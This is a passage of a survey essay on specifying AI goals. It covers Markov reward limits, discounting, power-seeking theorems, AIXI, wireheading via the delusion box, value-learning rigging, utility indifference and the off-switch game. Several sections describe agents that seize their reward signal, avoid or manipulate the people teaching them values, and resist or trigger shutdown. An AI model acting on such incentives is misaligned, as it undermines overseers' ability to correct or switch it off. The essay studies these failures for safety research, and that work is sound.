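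Bowling and colleagues are less worried by the psychological evidence that people break the classic conditions in practice. They reply that people's behavior is distinct from their goals. This seems right, but it doesn't help with someone who has thought about justice and mercy and still declines to rank them.

### Several aims, caution and keeping a way back

The five conditions are hard to apply to a particular task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, looked at three families of tasks that engineers might actually want. They required a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one and the agent may end up with any of the others. (If only the best policy mattered, a Markov reward could pick out any fixed rule from states to actions, for instance by paying 1 whenever the agent follows it. But a designer who could write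 that reward would already know what the agent should do in every state.)

The first family has several aims. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can combine them only by giving each a fixed weight, such as two points for speed and three for safety. Except in trivial cases, it can't express putting safety strictly first, improving whichever aim is doing worst, or securing enough of one thing and then as much as possible of another. Gabriel expected moral theories that require only "enough" to fit reinforcement learning less well, and the proof supports this for thresholds like these.

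It is also hard to express caution with a reward function. Suppose an agent can have 5 for certain or a 50% chance of 11. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes it. Economists model a cautious person with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can reproduce such a function for every possible history. A designer can only multiply the original return by a positive constant or add a constant, and neither makes the agent more cautious. Reproducing the function is possible in some environments, such as those where only one route leads to each state, but the designer would need to know the environment in detail.

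The last family, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do. An example is the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to where it started. Engineers who know a building well could list every room with no way back and penalise the robot for entering one, but the list would be wrong for the next building. Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task never depended on what was possible. This limitation matters because people want such rules most when the agent will work somewhere they haven't fully mapped.

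### What memory repairs

The usual reply is that the designer should add information to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and hasn't had it yet. If the state includes unfilled requests, an ordinary Markov reward is enough. Engineers can add this memory with a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks which stage a task has reached. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends reward machines to noisy rewards, which the original version couldn't represent.

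The car example is easy to fix in the same way. If the state includes the side the car used on the last street, the designer can penalise a change. Another solution is to use several rewards. Suppose one reward gives +1 for keeping left on the first street and −1 for keeping left on the second, and another gives the opposite. If we again ignore the discount, requiring both totals to be at least zero allows only left-left and right-right. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that multiple rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies of this kind.

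To be cautious, the agent has to remember how much it has already earned. If each reward is the increase in the square root of the running total, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66, so the agent declines the gamble. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds such a running total, called stock, and uses it for several sorts of caution and for goals such as keeping a quantity near a target. The researchers also trained one agent to play Pong, then set the score it should finish with by changing its starting stock. The agent could reach various scores within a range. This is a good but narrow example of changing a trained agent's goal without retraining it.

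Memory does not let a reward function express every goal. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) considered a goal with one infinitely bad outcome, where any chance of that outcome is worse than any safe alternative. This breaks continuity, because no gamble that risks the outcome is as good as a safe result, whatever the odds. They proved that such a goal needs two numbers. The agent first compares its options by the chance of staying safe, and compares them by ordinary reward only if those chances are equal.

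Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages also violate independence. Suppose a factory must keep its average emissions to 10 tonnes a day. Plan X earns 10 a day and emits 14 tonnes, while plan Y earns 5 and emits 8, so Y is better because X breaks the limit. If the factory instead idles on a random half of all days, earning nothing and emitting 2 tonnes on each, X averages earnings of 5 and emissions of 8 tonnes, while Y averages 2.5 and 5 tonnes. Both plans now meet the limit, so X is better. Keeping a record of yesterday's emissions doesn't remove this reversal.

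| Goal | Does a richer state let one reward express it? |
|---|---|
| Keep to the same side on both streets | Yes, with a memory of the last side used |
| Bring coffee only after a request | Yes, with a memory of unfilled requests |
| Prefer a safe 5 to a gamble worth 5.5 | Yes, with a running total |
| Always be able to return to the start | Only if the state includes a map of what is possible |
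| Avoid one outcome at any price | No, it needs a second reward that takes priority |
| Keep average emissions within a limit | No |
| Leave justice and mercy unranked | No |

The repairs can also give the agent much more to learn. An agent that has to remember twenty yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible memories for every situation it can be in, and may need to learn what to do in many of them. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) instead replaces the discounted sum with other ways of combining rewards. This changes which behaviour is best, but works directly only if the agent can update the result step by step with a fixed amount of memory. It can do that for the smallest reward so far, for example, but not for the median.

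*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares eleven ways of stating goals and describes a trade-off between what each can express and how easy it is to compute with. Most of the eleven can express more than a Markov reward. The paper lists the ease of computing as unknown for goals that require only enough of something. A designer can therefore often express goals that a Markov reward cannot, but only people with simple additive goals can use the best-tested algorithms without extra work.

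### The discount as a value

Even a designer with a simple additive goal has to choose a discount factor, and this choice has moral consequences. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a benefit 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its full value. The agent would prefer a benefit of 1 now to a benefit of 10,000 in 1,000 steps, because it values the later one at only 0.43. Hafner and colleagues used 0.997 for all their tasks, which raises the weight at 1,000 steps to about 0.05.

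How long 1,000 steps take depends on the length of a step. They take less than two minutes for a robot that acts ten times a second, but nearly three years for a program that makes one decision a day. An engineer who copies the setting from one to the other changes how much the future matters, probably without meaning to.

There is no obviously neutral value to use instead. Without a discount, the total reward over an endless future can be infinite for good and bad policies alike. Some researchers use the average reward per step, but Abel and Ho note that this is harder to compute. A simple long-run average also gives no weight to any benefit that eventually ends, however large. Bowling and colleagues cite work by Silviu Pitis showing that a fixed discount can't capture every preference that seems rational. They let the discount vary from one step to the next, which is more flexible but still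 requires someone to choose the values.

### A rule against lying

Gabriel thought the choice of technique would make some moral theories, such as act utilitarianism, easier to encode than others, such as those based on rights. A rule against lying is a good test of this, because many people think lying is wrong even when it would do some good.

Suppose a shop's sales assistant is an AI agent whose reward depends only on outcomes, such as sales and returned goods. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls rewards of this kind consequentialist, because it makes no difference how an outcome came about. A sale made by lying then earns the same reward as an honest one. But reinforcement learning also allows the designer to base rewards on actions, for example by subtracting 100 for every lie.

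The assistant will still lie if doing so earns 150, because the penalty for a lie is only 100. It may also lie once now to avoid lying three times later. With a discount factor of 0.99, three lies 50 steps away carry a discounted penalty of about 181, so it lies now. If they are 200 steps away, the discounted penalty is only about 40, so it stays honest for the time being. Someone who believes in a rule against lying would not lie in either case, whatever the discount factor.

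A bigger penalty can solve the problem in a familiar setting. If the assistant always has an honest option and can never gain more than 1,000 by lying, a penalty of 1,001 makes honesty optimal. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that one reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But a penalty of 1,001 is too small if a new customer arrives and a lie could win an order worth 5,000.

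They don't discuss lying, but their two-number goal looks like the natural remedy, with honesty as the number that takes priority. No sale could then justify a lie. In their version, however, everything that follows the infinitely bad event is equally bad, so an assistant that had lied once would have no reason to be honest again. The designer could instead subtract one from the priority number for each lie, but then the assistant would again lie once to avoid lying three times. It might also refuse to talk to customers at all, if that made a later lie even slightly less likely.

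The designer could also remove lying from the list of available actions. This gives the rule people wanted, because the agent never weighs a lie against anything. But the rule is then part of the mechanism, so changing the reward later can't change it. An agent that talks also has no separate "lie" action to remove. The same sentence can be honest or a lie depending on what the speaker believes, so the reward needs information about the agent's beliefs, which a description of the shop doesn't contain. A reward model trained on human judgements would need that information too.

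In a footnote, Gabriel describes constrained optimisation, in which an agent maximises its reward within fixed limits, as perhaps the most promising way to respect rights. But he notes that designers must specify the limits fully in advance, and that the agents tend to respect them only approximately.

So he was largely right about rules like this one, though "harder" is a better word than "impossible". I am less sure that act utilitarianism is easy. Its structure matches, but a utilitarian who counts everyone's happiness equally, whenever they live, has to object to the discount. An agent also can't infer happiness from the state of a shop any better than it can infer belief.

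### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

A design could accept a wide range of rewards and still produce similar behaviour for most of them. Bostrom argued in 2012 for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it for reinforcement learning in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

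Suppose a robot is at a junction. If it turns left, it enters a room and stays there forever. If it turns right, it enters a hall, chooses one of three other rooms, and stays there forever. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best room is on the right. Turning right is therefore optimal for three quarters of the assignments, provided the robot gives enough weight to the future. If the room on the left is where engineers switch the robot off, then most of the assignments make it optimal to avoid being switched off, even though the rewards were assigned without regard to shutdown.

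Turner and colleagues generalised this with a symmetry condition. Roughly, the options in one direction must include a copy of the options in the other, so that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its values among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They measured a state's "power" by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

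This result is discouraging for a laboratory that hopes to replace an agent's goal, because the agent may judge accepting a new goal by its current reward, much as it would judge any other action, such as turning left.

But the proof assumes exact symmetries, which the real world seldom has. "Most" refers to shuffled versions of a reward, not to the rewards engineers would write, and an engineer can reward the robot for turning left. The result also depends on the discount, γ. If the best room on the right gives a reward of 4, the room on the left gives 3 and the hall gives nothing, turning right is optimal only when γ is above 0.75, because the room on the right takes one step longer to reach.

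The result also depends on attaching rewards to states. Turner later showed that the tendency can disappear if a goal can score every sequence of actions and observations separately. A robot in the room on the left can still press buttons in as many different orders as a robot anywhere else, so a goal can favour just as many sequences there. So the bias towards keeping options open comes partly from the formal language used to state the goal.

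The proof also applies only to agents that act optimally, which trained agents usually don't. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended it to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. But in an essay that same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner warned against assuming that a trained agent pursues its reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these may amount to a different goal or a set of habits. For example, an agent trained to find diamonds might learn to dig wherever it sees a certain kind of rock. Turner has since cautioned against citing the 2021 theorem as evidence that trained AI systems will seek power.

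## AIXI: an idealised agent that accepts any reward

An agent trained by reinforcement learning may not end up pursuing its reward. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent, avoids this problem because it is defined as maximising expected reward. It starts out knowing nothing about its environment, and Hutter did not specify what the rewards are for, which makes AIXI the most explicit design that leaves the goal open. The whole design can be written in one line, so we can look for the places where it still builds in values.

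### The formula

At each step AIXI takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. If it will live for m steps, it chooses its action at step k like this:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every computer program q that would output exactly these observations and rewards, given the past and planned actions. Each program is a hypothesis about how the environment works.

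| Part of the formula | What it does |
|---|---|
| Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) | Weighs a possible future by the programs that predict it; each extra bit in a program's length ℓ halves its weight |
| rₖ + … + rₘ | Adds up the rewards in that future |
| Σ(oₖrₖ) | Combines everything the environment might send back |
| max(aₘ) | Assumes that AIXI will also choose well at later steps |
| argmax(aₖ) | Picks the action with the highest total |

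Suppose AIXI has one step left, and only two programs still fit what it has seen. One is 10 bits long and the other 12, so the shorter one gets four times the weight, or 80% against 20%. The left button gives a reward of 3 if the shorter program is correct, the right button gives 10 if the longer one is correct, and otherwise the reward is 0. The expected reward is 2.4 for the left button and 2 for the right, so AIXI presses left.

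In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) traces the weighting to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

Nobody can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell whether a given one will ever produce its next output. Researchers have built approximations, and Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. AIXI also serves as a theoretical limit. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts "Universal AI", the theory built around AIXI, at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence.

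### A goal made of perceptions

The reward in the formula is something AIXI perceives, so Yudkowsky's example of making diamonds doesn't fit. *Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, explains that engineers know what the output of one of AIXI's programs means because it has to match the signal from, say, AIXI's camera. But they have no general rule for finding diamonds inside the program, even if it contains a model of every atom in the world. They could reward AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds, but then it would do best by taking control of the camera and showing itself pictures.

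In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this kind of shortcut with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the environment and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to change whatever comes through. They compared four agents that choose actions as AIXI does but have different goals.

| Agent | What it tries to increase | Does it keep using the box? |
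|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Its reward signal | Yes, it sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | The chance of soon observing that a goal has been reached | Yes, it shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, it feeds itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses it can rule out | No, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself |

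The first agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If it earns an average reward of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure. It only has to replace its reward, so it can keep observing the world while it uses the box. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their other observations too, so they can no longer see the world.

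Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs, and their argument for the knowledge-seeking agent uses a version that already knows its true environment. But the reasoning for the reward-driven agent is simple and hard to fault. It counts against neutrality because the designers' choice of reward stops mattering. An agent rewarded for winning at chess and one rewarded for cleaning floors would both set their reward to 1 and leave it there.

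However, they might not sit idle. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment could overwrite. In a simplified case, the reward-driven agent's best strategy was the same as that of an agent whose only goal was to keep its code intact.

### The language the hypotheses are written in

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In the two-button example, another language might need only 11 bits for the longer program. The odds would then be two to one, the left button would be worth 2 and the right one about 3.3, and AIXI would press right, even though its goal and evidence had not changed.

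For a system that only makes predictions, the choice of language matters fairly little. Switching languages changes the total number of mistakes by at most a constant, because new evidence corrects the early bias. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee, because the evidence it gets depends on its actions.

Suppose, for example, that AIXI is in a room with a closed door and that rewards range from 0 to 1. In the language AIXI uses to describe hypotheses, a very short program says that everything is normal inside the room, but that opening the door will bring a reward of 0 forever. Because the program is so short, AIXI gives this strange hypothesis a high probability, say 99%. Opening the door is then worth at most 0.01, so AIXI stays as long as it expects more than that from the room. Inside the room, the strange hypothesis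 makes the same predictions as the ordinary ones, so its probability never falls. AIXI could therefore stay forever, even if the room's rewards are low, and never learn that opening the door is harmless.

Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior" and prove that one exists for any behaviour a computer could carry out, as long as the behaviour keeps earning a little reward. Such a prior could make AIXI predict only a third of the digits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. They also found a language that makes every action look equally good throughout a fixed lifetime.

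In 2012 Hutter described the measure of intelligence based on this theory as objective, and AIXI as "essentially unique". In 2015 he and Leike called the same measure "entirely subjective". With a suitable choice of language, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their examples are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define what makes a language natural. This makes it hard to defend AIXI by ruling such languages out. One proposal is to accept only languages that translate easily to and from a standard language, but this leaves open which language should be the standard. It may not exclude much either, because by Leike and Hutter's figures, a program in the standard language would need only about seven extra bits to run in the language that keeps AIXI in the room.

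A better remedy is to make the agent explore more than seems best given its beliefs. One such agent eventually overcomes the bias of any language, in the sense that its average performance approaches the best possible. But to do this, it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

This bias is in AIXI's beliefs, not its goal, but it has much the same effect. An agent that stays in a room because it expects disaster outside behaves just like one that wants to stay. If engineers changed what the reward was for, the agent would still stay, as long as staying earned some reward. Someone who examined only the part of the design that specifies the goal would therefore miss the bias.

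### What happens when a prediction runs out

Some of AIXI's programs predict some number of steps and then produce nothing more. No algorithm can find all of these programs, so AIXI has to include them. As a result, the probabilities it gives to what it will see next may add up to less than 1. For example, AIXI might give a 50% chance to seeing light next and a 30% chance to seeing darkness, leaving the other 20% unassigned.

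Martin, Everitt and Hutter proposed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the missing probability is AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. They proved that, for an agent like AIXI, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. The missing probability could also just reflect ignorance, since a program that stops producing output doesn't show that the world has ended.

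Wyeth and Hutter (2025) faced this question in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* when they extended AIXI to goals other than reward. They did so partly for safety. AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it was given, so Wyeth and Hutter wanted a more general agent, perhaps with "a modular and user-specifiable utility function". Their utility function gives a number to a whole history of actions and perceptions, which leaves open what number to give a history that stops halfway.

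In one of their examples, an agent can press button 1 for a reward of 1 or button 2 for a reward of 2 at every step. Each time it presses button 2, there is a 50% chance that the prediction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward counts at half its value, the second at a quarter, and so on.

If the end of the prediction means death, always pressing button 1 is worth 1 and always pressing button 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe button 1. For the case where it means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter consider a cautious rule under which the agent assumes the worst future it thinks possible. Here, that is a reward of 1 at every step, the lowest possible reward. Always pressing button 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it despite the risk.

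Small changes to the scale of rewards matter too. If the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, even though neither button ever gives it, the worst possible future becomes as bad as death and the cautious agent goes back to button 1. Subtracting 3 from both rewards would make no difference to an agent that could not die, but under the death reading it makes button 2 the better choice, because dying is better than receiving only negative rewards. A designer who has chosen a goal therefore still has to decide how good or bad it is for the agent's interaction with its environment to end.

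Wyeth and Hutter don't settle the matter. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. The cautious rule has a technical advantage: computers can approximate its values from below in cases where they can't do so for the death reading. But this mathematical convenience is no reason to think an agent ought to value things that way.

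Their extension accepts any continuous utility function, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can't make a large difference. This excludes some goals. Suppose an agent gets 0.9 for first pressing a button at step 10, 0.99 for waiting until step 100, and nothing if it never presses. Pressing one step later is always better, so no best plan exists. This limit is mild. The larger one is that utility still depends only on the agent's actions and perceptions, so the agent can't have the goal of making diamonds.

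### Goals that outlive their terms

Engineers who found a way to state a goal in terms of objects in the world, such as diamonds, would still face two difficulties, according to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*. They may not know how the agent's model represents a diamond, and they may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. If they define a diamond in terms of atoms and the agent then discovers that atoms aren't fundamental, the best model of the world may no longer contain anything that the goal refers to.

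de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, noted that AIXI avoids this problem because its possible perceptions stay the same however its theories change. He found that unsatisfactory, since people who build agents care about the world and a reward signal only stands in for it. He looked instead for a way to translate a goal from an old model into a new one.

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to be in the rightmost cell. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. His method matches the cells of the two models so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible. The right end of the new corridor matches the right end of the old one, so the agent goes there, as most people would expect.

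The result is less clear if the agent's goal was to stand in the third cell from the left. De Blanc's method matches the old third cell fully to the new fourth cell, and only about half to the new third, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is right if its designer wanted it next to the right end, but wrong if the designer wanted it third from the left. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old model, so the designer didn't need to say which one mattered. De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

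*Ontology identification* argues that such translations decide questions of value. An agent that wants diamonds made of carbon may learn that some carbon atoms have two extra neutrons. A person or a rule then has to decide whether those atoms count. The article compares this to asking whether chimpanzees are people once we know that minds are made of parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. A goal that was complete when engineers installed it can therefore become incomplete as the agent learns more, even if nobody changes the goal.

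### Defining goals over a model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) responds to the delusion box with an agent that first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the state of the model. In one example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can overwrite what it sees, but it doesn't, because it would then lose track of the hidden variable, since the pattern the variables follow has a 1% chance of slipping at every step.

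The example shows that a different kind of goal can remove the incentive to cheat, but Hibbard notes that this depends on the environment being uncertain. In a fully predictable environment, the agent could learn the pattern once and then lose nothing by blinding itself. The designer also has to describe the target before the agent has a model, for example as "the variable that is not observed" or as a named person's health. If nothing in the learned model fits the description, or if several things do, the agent may fail.

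Hibbard accepts that his approach can't work in every environment, but says that no approach could, because a designer who knew nothing about an environment could not state a sensible goal for it. In his view, even a designer who relies on a reward signal makes the important assumption that rewards from the environment accurately indicate what the agent should do. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AIXI's use of reward involves no assumptions.

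Mennen goes further in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) by moving the goal inside the sum over programs. The utility function then receives the program that runs the world, along with the agent's actions, and only has to determine what happens and how desirable it is. In principle, this agent could be given the goal of making diamonds, but somebody would have to write a function that could recognise a diamond in any program. *Ontology identification* gives an extreme case, a program that predicts AIXI's camera input by simulating a civilisation whose members make the predictions. The function would have to find the idea of a diamond in their thoughts.

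Yudkowsky considers the limit on goals specific to AIXI. He reports that other formal designs, including agents that can reason about and modify themselves, all have "a free choice of utility function". But a design that allows any utility function doesn't supply one that picks out diamonds.

A more practical idea in *ontology identification* is to restrict the agent to hypotheses that people can read, such as models made of objects and causes. Engineers could then refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond", which they can't do with an arbitrary program. The restriction might fail if the best model simulated an unreadable program. It would also make some goals easier to state than others, as a firewall's vocabulary does.

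Hibbard also proved that, under some common assumptions, an agent that could rewrite its own utility function would choose not to. He offered this as reassurance that such agents would not choose to delude themselves. It also means that a laboratory that has translated a goal badly can't rely on the agent to correct it.

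## Agents designed to receive their values later

Hibbard's agents are reluctant to rewrite their own goals, which is also a problem for a laboratory that hasn't chosen a goal yet. An agent that works while people decide what it should value needs some way of choosing between actions. That way of choosing is already a preference, and it may give the agent a reason to resist other values.

Like Bostrom, Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that an agent will usually protect its present goal. An agent that loves books, for instance, has good reason to guard against a change that would make it burn them. Omohundro allows exceptions when the goal refers to the agent's own stored goal, when the goal takes up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile, and when the agent openly adopts a taste for revenge to deter its rivals. None of these helps the laboratory, because in each case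 the agent changes its goal to serve the goal it already has.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that arguments of this sort prove as much as people think. An agent may have several goals, and if one of them is respect for what people want, then resisting people sets back that goal even if it advances others. This is a fair point about agents in general, but it helps only if someone has already given the agent a goal that favours people, and the laboratory had hoped to leave such choices until later.

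The laboratory can't leave the goal out either. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that a blank slate would have no motivation to do anything, including learning. But an agent with some values can influence the lessons it receives. If it learns by questioning people, it might ask when they are tired or phrase the question to suggest an answer.

### Cake or Death

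Armstrong's main example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is split 50-50 on whether it should bake people cakes or kill them. It can either bake one cake or kill three people, and each cake or death counts for one point if it is the right thing to produce. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmers which is right, and their answer will settle it.

A natural way to score an action a is to consider each world w that it might lead to, including what the programmers say there:

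Σ(w) P(w | a) × Σ(u) P(u is right | a) × u(w)

Here u stands for each set of values the agent might adopt, and u(w) is the number of points world w gets under those values. The formula scores every world by the agent's present 50-50 split. If the agent asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which is worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

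The remedy is to replace P(u is right | a) with P(u is right | w), so that the agent judges each world by the values it would have there:

| | Told "cake" | Told "death" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking, judged by present values | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Asking, judged by later values | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Not asking | – | – | 1.5 |

Asking now scores 2, so the agent asks. Armstrong warns that the original mistake is easy to make without noticing.

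The corrected agent can still go wrong if it foresees the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values officially stay at 50-50, and three deaths still score 1.5. So it avoids asking again, this time because it knows what it would learn. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, it would be keen to ask, and would even give up some points to do so.

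To prevent this, Armstrong requires that no action should change the agent's expected values:

Expected P(u is right) after a = P(u is right) now

The agent can still learn by asking. If it is 50% confident that it should value cake, the answer may move that confidence to 0% or 100%, provided that it considers the two outcomes equally likely. But if it already knows that the answer will be "cake", it has to value cake now, so it gains nothing by not asking.

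Even this condition isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. It expects 1.5 points, because it will make three of the easy thing, which has a 50% chance of being the right one. If a reliable person is about to say "the right thing is the hard one", the agent expects only 1 point after hearing it. It will therefore avoid that person, even though the chance that cake is right and the chance that death is right both stay at 50%. Armstrong strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact, such as "cake is easy". He admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, or whether the condition is too strict to be useful.

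### Agents that rig their own lessons

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, trained agents that behaved in this way. Each agent moved around a small grid and had to ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. A banker got a reward of 10 for money, a doctor got a reward of 1 for a stethoscope, and every step reduced the reward by 0.1.

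In one version, the agent knew that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It walked to its mother for her answer and then back to the money, for a total of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have brought 9.9, but the reward function counted only answers that the agent had actually received. In another version, both parents would say "doctor". The agent avoided them and took the money, which it scored at 4.9 because, without an answer, its reward function was still undecided. Under the doctor's reward function, it earned −0.1 when it could have earned 0.9.

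Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with. An agent may still be able to manipulate a process that isn't riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent will be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its side loses instead. White and black remain equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will make the change because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

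The stricter requirement is that the reward function should depend only on facts the agent can't influence. An instruction to maximise whatever reward people wrote down an hour ago meets this requirement, but an instruction to maximise whatever they write down an hour from now doesn't, because the agent could write the note itself. The second instruction would meet it if it referred instead to what people would have written if they had never switched the agent on.

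This repair doesn't suit a laboratory that wants to learn from experience. If people changed their minds about privacy after living with household robots for a year, an agent following the repaired instruction would have to ignore the change, because it wouldn't have happened without the robots. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that the safer kinds need a lot of work in advance. So the laboratory can leave the values open only if it decides how the agent will learn them before the agent starts learning.

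### Compensating an agent for a change of goal

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to the change. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator unless it had nothing to gain.

Armstrong later extended the idea from shutdown to changes of goal. When engineers switch the agent from utility function u to utility function v, its new score becomes:

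v − E(v, if the switch happens) + E(u, if it doesn't)

Suppose a robot expects 80 points if it keeps cleaning, and engineers want to switch it to gardening, where it expects 30. The formula subtracts 30 and adds 80 if the switch happens, so the robot expects 80 points either way and has no reason to block the switch or hasten it. Both adjustments are constants after the switch, so they don't affect how the robot gardens.

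Until the switch, the robot gives no weight to gardening. It would throw out the garden tools if that made the floor even slightly cleaner. Armstrong accepts that such an agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says indifference requires it. This is a serious bias towards the temporary goal if a laboratory plans to wait ten years before choosing the agent's values.

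Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tested the approach on the simpler problem of a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that would lead an agent to:

- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not prevent anyone from pressing it;
- not press it itself or cause others to press it;
- make sure that any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

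Indifference gives the first of these, but it leads the agent to plan as if nobody will press the button. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when the button is pressed would take a little extra work, which the agent won't do because it sees no benefit. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the goal of this research as an agent that wants to keep its switch working, and indifference alone doesn't produce one.

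The agent may also press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent considers only the cases where the button stays unpressed, and with the arm built, the coin lands heads in all of them, so it values building the arm at 10. An agent that can't reach the button might do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press it.

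Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second fault. The first seemed harder to fix, because an agent can't both act exactly as its normal goal requires and spend effort on keeping itself correctable.

### The off-switch game

Uncertainty can give an agent a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever a certain person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

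Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot waits because it can learn about its goal from the person's decision.

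The robot loses this reason to wait if it becomes certain. If it is sure that the action is worth 10, and the person makes a mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, so the robot will go ahead without permission. Sometimes we want that, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is certain may also be wrong.

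Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then can't identify which actions are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that a robot may avoid shutdown even when it shares the same goal as a rational person, if each can see things that the other can't.

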